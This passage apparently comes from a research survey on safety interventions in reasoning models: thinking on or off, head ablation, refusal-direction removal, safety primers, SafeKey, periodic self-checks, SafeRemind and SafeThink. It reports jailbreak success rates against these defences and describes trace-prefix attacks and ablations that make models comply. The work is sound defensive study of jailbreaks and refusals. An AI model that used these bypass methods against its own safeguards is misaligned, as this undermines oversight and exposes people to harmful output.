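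Part of ZeroThink's benefit may come from the safety metrics, which cover the trace and the answer together, so a response with an unsafe trace and a safe answer may count as unsafe. On StrongReject, both parts were safe in 41.1% of the models' normal responses, and another 22.4% had an unsafe trace but a safe answer. If a response counts as safe only when both parts are safe, deleting the traces would raise the safe share from 41.1% to 63.5% without changing any answers. On WildJailbreak, the same calculation gives a rise from 49.0% to 57.1%.

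Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring refusals in the output. They cut the thinking progressively shorter and forced the model to answer. Refusals became more frequent and the refusal cliff became smaller. The fixed text that closes the trace was the same however much thinking they removed, so the cliff must depend partly on what the model wrote earlier. For example, a trace that has already worked out half of a harmful answer may make a helpful opening more likely.

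More recent results don't show the same benefit from extra thinking. When Ri and colleagues forced their models to continue past the point where they would normally stop, the later thinking still rarely changed the outcome. This suggests that more thinking isn't a reliable way to improve safety decisions, though it doesn't directly contradict the MoreThink result, because the models and measures were different.

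### Thinking on and thinking off

Ri and colleagues also compared thinking with no thinking on their full sets of harmful and benign prompts. They sampled 32 responses per prompt in each setting and labelled a prompt as refused if more than half of the responses were refusals. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same label in both settings, depending on the model and prompt set.

Where labels did change, no model improved on both harmful and benign prompts. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more, which improved their results on benign prompts but worsened them on harmful ones. GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more, with the opposite effect. Thinking seems to have changed how readily the models refused more than how well they distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

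A majority label is a coarse measure. It stays the same if thinking raises the number of refusals from 18 to 30 out of 32, but changes if the number rises from 16 to 17. Ri and colleagues therefore also counted any shift in the refusal rate in the right direction as an improvement, and reached the same conclusion.

These results fit the hypothesis that the outcome is settled before thinking, but they don't establish it. If the label stays the same without thinking, the model doesn't need the trace to reach that outcome, but it may still use the trace when it has one. For at least one model and set of prompts, thinking also reversed the outcome on about 30% of requests, which is a considerable share.

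Other comparisons disagree about the direction of the effect. Mao and colleagues switched thinking on and off in three Qwen3 models, using 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak:

| Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |

*SafeRBench* (2025), which also tested Qwen3 models, reports that the effect of thinking depends on model size. Thinking increased risk in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion), but lowered risk and increased refusals in mid-sized models.

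The 10.6-point rise that Mao and colleagues found for Qwen3-32B also contrasts with *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, in which the same model's non-compliance barely changed. The prompts may explain much of this difference. WildJailbreak disguises harmful requests, for example as fiction, and the model can use its trace to develop the disguise into a reason to comply. A plainly worded request gives it less material for such a reason.

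Thinking also changed how Qwen3-32B refused. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* reports that refusals without any explanation fell from 18.3% to 8.9%, while those with an ethical explanation rose from 75.4% to 82.9%. Not all the other models showed this pattern, but in Qwen3-32B, safety reasoning in the trace seems to have affected the explanation more than the decision whether to refuse.

Switching thinking off can also put a model in an unfamiliar situation. Qwen3 models have a built-in switch and were trained to answer with or without thinking. But researchers have to force a model that always thinks to answer after an empty trace, which it may rarely or never have seen in training. A change in refusals could then reflect the unfamiliar format as well as the missing reasoning.

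### Silencing attention heads

Ablating a model's internal components changes its computation without changing the prompt. Yin and colleagues ablated attention heads that they held responsible for the refusal cliff, and removing about 3% of the heads was enough to bring the attack success rate below 10%. Without intervention, two of the distilled models they studied complied with 31% to 32% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench.

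Silencing 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score, but Yin and colleagues chose those heads using the same probe that produces the score, so silencing them was likely to raise it. The lower attack success rate is stronger evidence because a separate safety model judged the answers.

A low attack success rate can also be a sign that the model is damaged. Yin and colleagues warn that silencing many heads may stop the model from producing usable text. A safety judge would probably rate the unusable text as harmless. To keep the text usable, they silenced at most 3% of the heads when testing full answers and adjusted the remaining signals to keep them stable. Even a model that still writes fluently might refuse more harmless requests, which the attack success rate doesn't measure.

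Silencing the same number of randomly chosen heads is one way to check for general damage. Bogdan and colleagues made this comparison for heads that concentrate on a few sentences in a maths trace, usually ones that make a plan, express doubt or check earlier work. Silencing these heads lowered the model's accuracy more than silencing random ones, so having fewer heads didn't fully explain the loss.

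The head ablation is also weaker evidence about timing than the cliff might suggest. Yin and colleagues selected heads by their contribution at the end of the trace, but silencing, as they define it, removes a head's output at every position. The model may therefore have written a different trace from the first sentence on. Silencing the heads only at the closing tokens, with the original trace in place, would test whether the decision reverses there.

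They also acknowledge two general problems with this kind of ablation. One is self-repair, in which other components partly compensate for the ablated ones. This makes the ablated components look less important than they are, much as a removed cue looks unimportant if the model writes it again later. The other is that a model's internal signals mix information for many tasks, so an intervention aimed at refusal can affect unrelated abilities.

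### Removing a refusal direction

Both problems may have affected attempts to remove refusal from reasoning models. In the chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied, erasing a single direction largely stopped refusals with little effect on general ability. Yamaguchi and colleagues tried the same kind of ablation on four reasoning models. All four complied with harmful requests more often, but the effect was less reliable than in chat models. Scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value.

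Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that a single direction doesn't separate refusal from general ability as cleanly in reasoning models. Refusal may involve several directions, or the direction they measured may have been a poor estimate of the one that matters. The trace could also restore some of what the ablation removes. If the model still writes that its policy forbids the request, it may refuse because that sentence is now in its context.

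The loss of ability makes the rise in compliance harder to interpret, because a model that reasons less well may comply with a disguised request after failing to work out that it is harmful. The ablation can also change the trace itself. In one example, GPT-OSS-20B originally identified a request as disallowed in its trace and refused. After the ablation, it speculated in its trace that the user might have a legitimate purpose, and complied. The changed text may have caused the compliance, or the change in the hidden states may have caused both.

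Refusal directions look more dependable when researchers add them than when they erase them. The refusal vectors of Yang and colleagues could either increase or reduce refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model, as they had in the 8-billion one. Pushing the 7-billion model towards refusal cut the attack success rate from 59% to 27%, while pushing it away raised the rate to 87%. These results are compatible with the weaker effects of erasing a direction, because erasing tests whether the model needs the signal to refuse, while adding tests whether the signal is enough to produce a refusal. Pushing away from refusal also goes further than erasing, since it can move the hidden states past zero to the opposite side.

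The same distinction applies to text. A reminder adds a safety cue, which could make a model refuse even if removing the model's own spontaneous cues would not change how often it refuses.

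## Reminders at a fixed place or on a fixed schedule

The earliest safety reminders go in the prompt, before the model writes anything. Xie and colleagues introduced the self-reminder in 2023, before there were open reasoning models. As *PrimeGuard* (2024) describes it, the developer wraps the user's request in text that reinforces ethical behaviour. One version opens with "You should be a responsible ChatGPT and should not generate harmful or misleading content!" and repeats the point after the request. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that self-reminders significantly reduced successful jailbreaks of ChatGPT. Researchers still use self-reminders as a baseline. For example, *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) applies the wording above, including the name ChatGPT, to diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead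 of writing them in order.

The whole reasoning trace separates a reminder in the prompt from the answer. Such a reminder is also an instruction from outside the model, whereas a sentence inserted into the trace becomes part of the text the model is continuing. The learned token that Yang and colleagues tested worked well at the start of the trace but not at all at the start of the prompt, which suggests that a reminder's position affects how well it works. Most later work has therefore put reminders in the trace.

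### A sentence at the start of thinking

In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models to begin the trace with an eight-token sentence, "Let's think about safety first", when the prompt is harmful. They call this sentence the safety primer. Each safety example contains only a harmful prompt from WildJailbreak followed by the primer, so the training doesn't specify what the model should think next.

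The 8-billion-parameter model trained for 1.5 minutes on 40 of these examples and 40 solved maths problems that had no primer. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 400 harmful prompts and no maths problems, so it had no training examples of when to leave the primer out.

Jeung and colleagues also tested a version without training, in which a program inserts the primer at the start of every trace. The table compares both versions with normal thinking and with an empty trace (ZeroThink) in the 8-billion-parameter model. Lower harmfulness and higher accuracy are better.

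| | Normal | Primer inserted | Primer trained | Empty trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, StrongReject | 37.3 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Harmfulness, BeaverTails | 36.2 | 20.7 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Accuracy, MATH500 | 90.4 | 80.6 | 84.0 | 86.2 |
| Accuracy, GPQA | 44.4 | 52.5 | 48.0 | 45.5 |
| Accuracy, AIME 2024 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 40.0 |

Both versions made the model much safer. The inserted primer's 9.8 on StrongReject falls within the range that Yang and colleagues found for their safety prefixes in the same model. The trained primer's perfect score comes from only 60 prompts, and PAIR, a jailbreak in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, still succeeded 26.3% of the time, down from 95.0%.

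The results are mixed on whether the primer preserves reasoning ability, though Jeung and colleagues conclude that it does. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 6.4 points with the trained primer and 9.8 with the inserted one, while GPQA scores rose. The 3.3-point change on AIME is one problem out of 30. The empty trace did surprisingly well, perhaps because the model reasoned in its answer instead. The model took about as long on MATH500 with an empty trace as with normal thinking. The primer's advantage over the empty trace is clearer in a 32-billion-parameter model, where accuracy on AIME was 63.3% normally, 60.0% with the inserted primer and 30.0% with an empty trace.

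The 8-billion-parameter model used the primer less selectively than it was trained to. It wrote the primer 0.22 times per response on MATH500, 1.71 times on StrongReject and more than eight times on PAIR prompts. The primer sometimes appeared on ordinary maths problems, and on harmful prompts it often recurred later in the trace, although training had placed it only at the start. Jeung and colleagues interpret the repeats as the model checking itself when its reasoning starts to move towards harmful content. If so, training on a fixed cue has produced a dynamic one. But the counts don't adjust for length, and longer traces have more room for repeats. A model can also repeat a phrase because it has just learned it. Removing the later primers and resampling would show whether they contribute to safety.

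The wording matters a lot on harmless prompts. Jeung and colleagues trained the same model to begin with one of two alternative sentences, "I think it's a harmful request" or "I can't answer this question for safety reasons". Harmfulness on BeaverTails fell further, to 2.7 and 2.0 respectively, but accuracy on MATH500 dropped to 47.6% and 75.8%. Both models declined a maths problem about exchange rates. They had started writing these sentences on harmless prompts too, which ended their reasoning. A model trained with the safety primer also writes it on harmless prompts, but can still solve the problem.

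Jeung and colleagues also compared placing the primer at the start of the trace with adding "Wait, lastly we need to think about safety" at the end. On StrongReject, harmfulness was 30.4 points lower with the early reminder than with the late one in the 7-billion-parameter model, and 18.1 points lower in the 8-billion-parameter model. Given the scores for the inserted primer, the late reminder must have scored about 45 and 28, compared with 49.2 and 37.3 for no reminder. This fits the hypothesis that the first sentences determine the outcome. However, the two reminders differ slightly in wording, and a sentence at the very end leaves the model little or no room to think about safety before it answers.

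### Why opening words have such large effects

A short opening can change refusals even in a base model that has had no safety training. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) forced the base model Olmo-3-7B to start its responses in different ways on XSTest, which has 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones.

Starting with "I'm sorry" made the model refuse both safe and unsafe requests, including a question about stopping a Python process. When it started with "Okay" and a comma, the model gave harmful responses to 42.4% of the unsafe requests. With a full stop and a blank line before "Okay", it did so for 0.2%. After this last opening, the model usually reasoned about the request before responding, and its refusals were closer to those of the finished Olmo assistants.

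Wang and colleagues attribute such effects to the text that followed the same openings in the training data. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in the data for a late stage of Olmo's training. To test whether this association matters, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data and repeated that stage of training. They then forced the model to begin maths solutions with a full stop, a blank line and "Chicken". Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. "Chicken" was almost as effective a reasoning cue for the retrained model as "Okay", which gave 38.3%.

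They edited the data only for reasoning cues, so the explanation is less certain for refusals, where they compared the model's hidden states with hidden states from training documents. "I'm sorry" moved the model closer to refusal text, as expected. But both versions of "Okay" moved it closer to reasoning traces, even though one led to harmful responses about 200 times as often, so this comparison doesn't show what makes the two differ. Because the training documents include refusal text, even a base model with no separate safety training has seen examples of refusing.

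The same mechanism could explain much of the safety primer's effect. A sentence about considering safety may work because cautious text tends to follow such sentences in the training data, rather than because the model treats it as an instruction. Yang and colleagues' learned token isn't a word, yet it lowered the attack success rate more than their written prefixes did. So developers can't judge a reminder by how sensible it sounds, and one that works in one model may fail in another. Wang and colleagues, for example, found no opening that improved maths in Llama-3.1-8B.

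### Training the sentence after the restatement

Zhou and colleagues built SafeKey around the key sentence, the first one after the model restates the request. When the request is harmful, they train the model to write its own safety cue there, in whatever words fit, instead of inserting a reminder.

The training data contain 1,000 harmful prompts with examples of safety reasoning and 915 harmless prompts. For the first 60% of training, the model simply learns to reproduce the responses. Zhou and colleagues then add two objectives:

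- Safety classifiers: two small classifiers predict whether the prompt is safe. One uses the average hidden state over the prompt and the restatement, and the other uses the restatement alone. Their errors also adjust the model itself, so that its hidden states separate safe prompts from unsafe ones more clearly. Zhou and colleagues discard the classifiers after training.
- Masked prompt: the model has to predict the key sentence from the restatement while the prompt is hidden, so it can't ignore signs of harm in its own summary.

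The total loss, which training minimises, is

L = L_text + 0.2 L_classifiers + 0.2 L_masked

Zhou and colleagues compared SafeKey with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. GPT-4o scored each full response, including the trace, and only responses with the maximum harmfulness score counted as harmful. The table shows the average over six sets of harmful prompts and jailbreaks, then the XSTest score for not refusing safe requests.

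| Model size | Harmful: original | Harmful: fine-tuned | Harmful: SafeKey | XSTest: original | XSTest: fine-tuned | XSTest: SafeKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 51.9% | 25.6% | 17.8% | 94.4 | 77.2 | 70.4 |
| 8 billion | 49.5% | 23.2% | 16.3% | 96.8 | 82.6 | 78.2 |
| 14 billion | 36.9% | 17.6% | 11.1% | 97.4 | 87.4 | 83.2 |

SafeKey lowered the harmful rate in all three models, but it also made them refuse more safe requests. Ordinary fine-tuning caused most of the extra refusals, and SafeKey added another 4 to 7 points. Zhou and colleagues argue that such borderline requests are rare in real use. Average scores on maths, coding and general knowledge changed little.

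The classifiers accounted for most of the improvement. Used alone, they lowered the harmful rate by 6.5 points on average, while the masked prompt alone lowered it by 1.7. When Zhou and colleagues averaged over all tokens instead of only the prompt and restatement, the models became less safe, which supports training the early part of the response. They conclude that early signals matter more. Another possible reason is that later sentences in the training responses often state the refusal outright, which would let a classifier succeed without any change to the early hidden states.

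### A check every 32 tokens

A reminder at one place can't respond to harm that appears later. Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, proposed progressive self-reflection, which checks the text repeatedly as the model writes it:

1. After every 32 tokens, generation pauses. A program puts the text so far into a template that asks whether it is harmless or harmful.
2. The program compares the probabilities that the model gives to "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word.
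3. If "harmless" is at least as likely, the program removes the template and the model continues.
4. Otherwise, the program discards everything after the last checkpoint that passed. The model then writes a new continuation from there, or the program supplies a safe fallback response.

The checks happen at fixed points, but corrections follow only when a check fails. The check also isn't quite a reminder, because the program removes the template before the model continues the text. The question about harm can therefore affect the outcome only through a correction.

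Phan and colleagues tested the method on ordinary chat and base models, so the checks applied to the answer and not to a reasoning trace. The table shows the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different numbers of checks:

| Harmful prompts | None | One | Eight | Until the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HExPHI (direct harmful requests) | 77.5% | 11.1% | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| AutoDAN (automated jailbreaks) | 72.9% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
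| Language games | 88.6% | 85.2% | 60.3% | 46.2% |
| CodeChameleon (requests disguised as code) | 96.4% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 60.5% |

On the first two sets, one check gave most of the benefit. A harmful answer to an undisguised request is easy to recognise after a few words. In the language games and disguised code, one check did almost nothing and later checks helped more, probably because the harm became visible only as the answer developed. About half of these attacks succeeded even with checks until the end. Phan and colleagues point out that the method can catch only what the model recognises as harmful.

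Repeated checks take time, so Phan and colleagues trained a small network to estimate from the model's hidden state how many checks a prompt needs, which makes the schedule partly dynamic. In a test where harmful answers had already begun, this version had an attack success rate of 8%, compared with 10% for a single fixed check. On a set of harmless summarising tasks, it took about 4,000 seconds, compared with 4,822 for the fixed check. They later varied the interval between checks and found that 16 tokens balanced safety and speed better than 32. Accuracy on maths, summarising and multiple-choice questions barely changed, but few of those tasks sound dangerous enough to trigger a false alarm.

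Li and colleagues found many unsafe reasoning traces that ended in safe answers. Applying the same check to traces would discard their harmful passages, which could remove reasoning that led to the refusal.

### A safety analysis at the end of thinking

A reminder at the end has one advantage over an earlier one, which is that the model can review its complete trace. Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, first tested whether models could use this information. They showed each model its own traces from prompts it had answered unsafely and asked it to look for safety risks. The models recognised the risk in 45% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. The 100% result for Qwen3-8B on XSTest rests on a single prompt, since that model had failed on only 0.5% of the 200 unsafe requests. The test also included no harmless prompts, so the figures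 don't show how often the models would raise a false alarm.

Miao and colleagues then trained models to write a safety analysis between the trace and the answer. In it, the model assesses whether the request is risky and whether the trace addressed the risk, then gives guidance for the answer. They generated the training examples from the model's own text. For a harmful prompt, the model first wrote a normal trace. They then gave it the prompt and trace again, with an instruction to analyse their safety, and it wrote the analysis and a new answer. The training example consisted of the original trace followed by the new analysis and answer. For an ordinary prompt, they kept the original trace and answer and added no analysis.

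Trained on 10,000 ordinary prompts, 10,000 harmful ones and 10,000 jailbreaks, the model learned when to include the analysis. It appeared in nearly all responses to harmful prompts and jailbreaks and almost never on general tasks. It appeared occasionally on safe requests that sound unsafe, usually followed by an answer. The analysis has a fixed place, but whether it appears depends on the request.

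In a second stage of training, each model wrote four responses to each of a further set of jailbreak prompts. Miao and colleagues scored the responses in this order, from best to worst:

- a safe answer with the analysis
- a safe answer without it
- an unsafe answer with the analysis
- an unsafe answer without it

A safe answer that included the analysis could also earn extra points if the trace and the analysis covered the risks thoroughly. The model then learned to prefer the best response to each prompt over the worst, using only prompts where the scores differed enough.

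Averaged over four models, the attack success rate fell from 16.2% to 3.6% on harmful requests and from 27.2% to 7.8% on jailbreaks. Over-refusal on XSTest hardly changed, from 3.5% to 3.6%. The benefit varied a lot between models. On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate fell from 32.5% to 1.5% in a 70-billion-parameter distilled model, but only from 35.4% to 27.1% in Qwen3-32B. The true rates may be higher, because Miao and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to detect unsafe answers. When Zhou and colleagues checked 50 WildJailbreak responses by hand, they found 19 harmful ones, of which Llama Guard 3 had flagged only 13.

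These results show that the end of the trace is not always too late to change the outcome. Miao and colleagues trained their models on thousands of examples in which an analysis led to a safe answer, while SAFEPATH's late sentence, which had a weak effect, was a short addition to the trace of a model without such training. It is unclear how much the analysis itself contributes, because the training could have made the models safer without it. Deleting the analysis from the trained models' responses and having them answer again would separate the two effects.

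### The case for fixed placement, and two objections

Fixed reminders are simple to add. Inserting the safety primer takes one line of code and doesn't require a detector, which might miss an unfamiliar attack. Fixed reminders can also come early, which matters in distilled models because the outcome is often decided within a sentence. Developers also know where the reminder will appear, so they can test it there before release.

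A fixed reminder at the start of the trace protects less when an attacker controls how the trace begins. Jeung and colleagues tried an attack that opens the trace with a sentence about giving the user clear instructions. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the trained primer lowered this attack's success rate only from 26.2% to 18.6%, a much smaller reduction than for most other attacks.

The main objection is that fixed reminders also act on harmless prompts. A primer that is always inserted does so by design, and even the trained version appeared on some maths problems. Jeung and colleagues measured its effects on maths, coding and general knowledge, where there is usually nothing to refuse. Safe requests that sound dangerous are a harder test. When Miao and colleagues retested SAFEPATH on such requests, using XSTest, over-refusal rose from 4% to 12% in the 8-billion-parameter model. Miao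 and colleagues' own method had low over-refusal, which suggests that the problem is less the reminder's fixed place than its use on requests that don't call for it.

A reminder at the start may also lose influence as the trace grows. Jeung and colleagues did not measure this for the safety primer. The nearest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who inserted "Okay" at the start of different paragraphs in maths solutions. In the first two paragraphs, it raised accuracy from 38% to around 70% and kept the hidden states closer to those of reasoning traces for the next 128 tokens. From the third paragraph on, the shift in hidden states was brief and accuracy fell below 38%. A late cue can therefore fade quickly, but these results do not show how long an early safety cue lasts in a trace of several thousand tokens.

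To measure the primer's loss of influence, researchers could start a trace with the primer, cut it at successive points and resample from each cut with and without the primer in the context. If the two refusal rates converged at later cuts, the primer's direct influence would have faded. This could be harmless, because the primer may already have led the model to write sentences that keep it likely to refuse without the primer. Fading would be a problem in traces where the model could still either refuse or comply after the primer had lost its influence.

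## Reminders triggered by the state of the trace

A program can also read the trace as the model writes it and insert a reminder only when some signal indicates that one is needed. Ordinary maths problems should then receive no reminder, while a trace that turns harmful halfway should still receive one. The result depends on how well the signal identifies which traces would benefit from a reminder, and at what point.

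### How SafeRemind works

Kim and colleagues based SafeRemind on entropy because it was lowest, on average, just before the safety questions in their labelled traces. The method needs no training and no second model:

1. A program sets a counter to zero and gives the model the prompt.
2. The model writes its next token.
3. If that token ends with a line break, the program computes the entropy of the model's prediction for the token after it.
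4. If the entropy is below a threshold and the counter is below a limit, the program picks a reminder at random from a preset list, adds it to the trace and raises the counter by one.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model closes the trace. The model then answers with the reminder still in its context.

By default, the threshold is 0.5, the limit is one reminder per trace, and the list contains one text. If only two tokens are possible, the entropy falls below 0.5 when one has a probability above about 80%.

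Predictable formatting can also trigger the reminder. If the padlock trace lists tools on numbered lines, the line after the second item will almost certainly begin with "3". The entropy there is close to zero, so the program inserts the reminder even though nothing in the reasoning has changed.

The reminder is long and forceful. It begins "Wait, is this request potentially harmful?" and then tells the model not to respond if the request falls into any of 14 categories, from violent crimes to fake news. It ends by warning that a disclaimer may not be enough, which targets traces in which the model recognises harm but still answers with a warning attached. The 14 categories closely match those of Llama Guard 3, the main model that Kim and colleagues used to score the answers, so the reminder gives the model much the same criteria used to score it.

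### Triggered and constant reminders

Kim and colleagues compared the triggered reminder with reminders that always appear in the prompt, the trace or the answer. They tested the 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench and the 250 safe prompts from XSTest.

| Reminder | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of benign prompts | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
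|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| Always in the prompt | 86% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
| Always in the trace | 100% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| Always in the answer | 99% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
| Triggered in the trace | 90% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

The triggered reminder led to 10 more unsafe answers out of 100 than the constant reminder in the trace, but 31 fewer refusals out of 250. It also lowered maths accuracy much less. Kim and colleagues write that the constant reminder in the trace lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 14 points, but their table shows a fall of 8.8 points; the 14-point fall was for the reminder in the answer.

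The refusal figures are approximate because Kim and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a fixed list, which includes the single words "illegal" and "unethical". A helpful answer explaining that crack is an illegal drug would therefore count as a refusal. A reminder about crime could make such words more common even in helpful answers, so the 19.2% may overstate how often the model refused.

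The reminder in the answer raised the share of safe answers from 53% to 99%, even though it arrives after the trace has ended. The outcome could therefore still change that late, at least under such a blunt instruction. Jeung and colleagues found only a weak effect from their late reminder, but it was a mild sentence about needing to think about safety.

### Timing, number and the missing control

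The table doesn't show that the triggered reminder is better timed, because the two reminders also differ in how many traces they appear in. The triggered reminder appears only where the entropy falls low enough, while the constant one is in every trace. Inserting the reminder into fewer traces at random would also make the model refuse fewer benign prompts.

The number of reminders also matters. When Kim and colleagues raised the limit from one to four, safe answers rose from 90% to 97% and refusals of benign requests from 19.2% to 24.4%. Safe answers were at 96%, 92% and 95% with limits of two, three and five, so differences of a few points between these settings are probably noise.

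Kim and colleagues did not run a control with one reminder at a random moment, which they would have needed to isolate the effect of timing. Their closest test reverses the rule, so the program inserts the reminder when entropy is *above* a threshold. The table below lists settings from both rules, each with at most one reminder, ordered by the share of safe answers.

| Insert the reminder when | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of benign prompts |
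|---|---|---|
| Never | 53% | 4.4% |
| Entropy is above 2.0 | 57% | 4.4% |
| Entropy is above 1.5 | 73% | 8.8% |
| Entropy is above 1.0 | 86% | 18.4% |
| Entropy is below 0.5 (default) | 90% | 19.2% |
| Entropy is above 0.5 | 90% | 24.4% |
| Entropy is below 1.0 | 94% | 27.2% |
| Entropy is below 1.5 | 95% | 27.6% |
| Entropy is below 2.0 | 96% | 28.0% |
| Always | 100% | 31.6% |

Safe answers and benign refusals rise together under every rule. Waiting for entropy to exceed 1.0 before inserting a reminder gave nearly the same balance as the default, with four fewer safe answers and two fewer benign refusals. The threshold seems mainly to control how often the program inserts reminders.

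The entropy threshold also changes how early the reminders appear. The model always chose its most likely token, so its trace should be the same in every setting until the reminder appears. The first line break with entropy below 2.0 can't come after the first one with entropy below 0.5. Raising the threshold of the low-entropy rule therefore brings the reminder forward or adds it to more traces, although Kim and colleagues describe the opposite effect. Raising the threshold of the high-entropy rule delays the reminder or removes it. The settings that worked best on harmful prompts may therefore have done so because the reminder appeared early and often.

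Two comparisons do favour low entropy. Inserting reminders at entropy below 0.5 gave the same number of safe answers as inserting them above 0.5, but 13 fewer benign refusals. Using up to two reminders at entropy below 0.5 gave 96% safe answers with 21.6% benign refusals, while a single reminder at entropy below 2.0 gave the same 96% with 28.0%. Low entropy may pick out harmful traces slightly better than chance, but these comparisons are weak evidence that it marks the moment when a decision becomes fixed.

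*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses the opposite rule. It intervenes when entropy is high, citing evidence that models are more likely to make mistakes or depart from their alignment when they are uncertain. The two methods change the text in different ways, so their results can't show which signal is better.

Research on maths has already used the kind of control that SafeRemind lacks. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) replaced some of a base model's tokens with a reasoning model's tokens at points where the two models disagreed. For comparison, it also replaced the same share of tokens at random points and, in a separate test, at the very start. Random replacement was consistently worse. Replacing the opening tokens helped but did not produce the full gain.

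A similar test of SafeRemind would need two controls. The first would test the timing by inserting the reminder at a random line break in the traces the trigger selects. The second would test the trigger's choice of traces by inserting the reminder into the same number of randomly chosen traces.

### A preset reminder or a tailored one

Kim and colleagues also had the model write its own reminder for each harmful prompt. With these tailored reminders, 68% of answers were safe, compared with 90% with the preset text. A refusal phrase appeared in 46% of the answers, fewer than the 52% with no reminder. Kim and colleagues found that the tailored reminders were often ambiguous, which they attribute to the influence of the harmful request.

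The tailored and preset reminders differ in firmness as well as tailoring. The instructions for the tailored version called for hesitation and a mention of possible risks, whereas the preset text is an order not to respond. A tailored reminder that also gave a clear order might have worked as well as the preset text.

The preset reminder worked in other models too. Safe answers on JailbreakBench rose from 67% to 98% in the 8-billion-parameter distilled model and from 71% to 98% in the 32-billion-parameter model. Models that were already fairly safe gained less. AM-Thinking-v1 rose only from 88% to 91%. Its score on the harmful half of XSTest fell from 88.5% to 85.0%, though the newer Llama Guard 4 rated nearly all the model's answers safe with or without the reminder.

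With SafeRemind, 88% to 97% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers were also safe under four kinds of jailbreak. The attack prompts targeted the model itself, so an attacker who knew about the reminder might do better. On PAIR, 91% of answers were safe but only 47% contained a refusal phrase. Many of the safe answers may have been harmless responses to requests whose purpose PAIR's rewriting had obscured.

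### SafeThink and the safety score

Entropy carries no information about what the trace is about. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, used a signal that depends on content. Their method, SafeThink, has a safety reward model, which is a separate model that scores text for safety, read the trace step by step:

1. The reasoning model proposes the next step.
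2. The safety model (Llama Guard 3 in the main tests) scores the trace so far, on a scale from −1 to 1.
3. If the score is at least 0, the step stays and the model continues.
4. If the score is below 0, the program discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and samples new versions of the step.

The reminder can therefore appear several times in one trace, or not at all. SafeThink also deletes the step that triggered the reminder, while SafeRemind deletes nothing.

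Ghosal and colleagues wanted the phrase to make the next step safe enough while changing the model's behaviour as little as possible. They express this as a choice of phrase s:

minimise D_KL[ π(· | x, z, s) ‖ π(· | x, z) ]
subject to P( R ≥ τ | x, z, s ) ≥ ρ

π gives the model's probabilities for the next step, x is the prompt and z is the trace so far. R is the safety score of the next step, τ is the lowest acceptable score, and ρ is the required chance of reaching it. The first line keeps the model's predictions with the phrase close to its predictions without it, and the second line requires that, with the phrase added, the next step has at least a ρ chance of an acceptable score.

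In practice, Ghosal and colleagues chose one phrase in advance. They had GPT-4 read unsafe traces and suggest corrections of one to five tokens, then measured how each affected the following steps. After "Wait, think again" and "Let's rethink step by step again", the next steps stayed below the safety threshold. Versions that mentioned safety met the threshold, and "Wait, think safely" had the highest safety score with only a small change in the model's predictions. Telling a model to reconsider was therefore not enough in this test unless the phrase also mentioned safety. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding by Jiang and colleagues that repeatedly adding a bare "Wait" made responses safer, but their method kept extending whole traces, while this test scored only the steps after one phrase.

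SafeThink also resamples, which could make a trace safer without any phrase. To check this, Ghosal and colleagues sampled up to 20 candidates for the next step without a phrase and kept the safest. In the three models they tested, even the safest candidate stayed below the threshold. With the phrase, two candidates were enough to cross it, so the phrase itself made safe steps much more likely. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) also samples several continuations after a safety phrase, but selects among them by how strongly they keep attending to the phrase.

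### How much safer SafeThink makes the models

Ghosal and colleagues used four sets of jailbreaks to test six open models that reason about images as well as text. Some of the jailbreaks hide the harmful request in an image, for example as written text. The attack success rate fell from 63.3% to 5.7% for LlamaV-o1 on JailbreakV-28K, and from 69.1% to 5.7% for R1-Onevision on Hades, a set of attacks that use images.

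The next table compares the average results for five of the models with those for an empty trace, a very short trace and the safety primer. The accuracy column shows performance on MathVista, a benchmark of maths problems with pictures.

| Defence | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| Empty trace | 31.1% | 54.4% |
| Very short trace | 31.8% | 53.0% |
| Safety primer | 31.8% | 60.9% |
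| SafeThink | 5.3% | 63.5% |

SafeThink was by far the safest option and barely reduced accuracy. It took only about 0.3 seconds longer per response than no defence. Replacing Llama Guard 3 with another safety model gave similar results, so the method doesn't seem to depend on one particular scorer.

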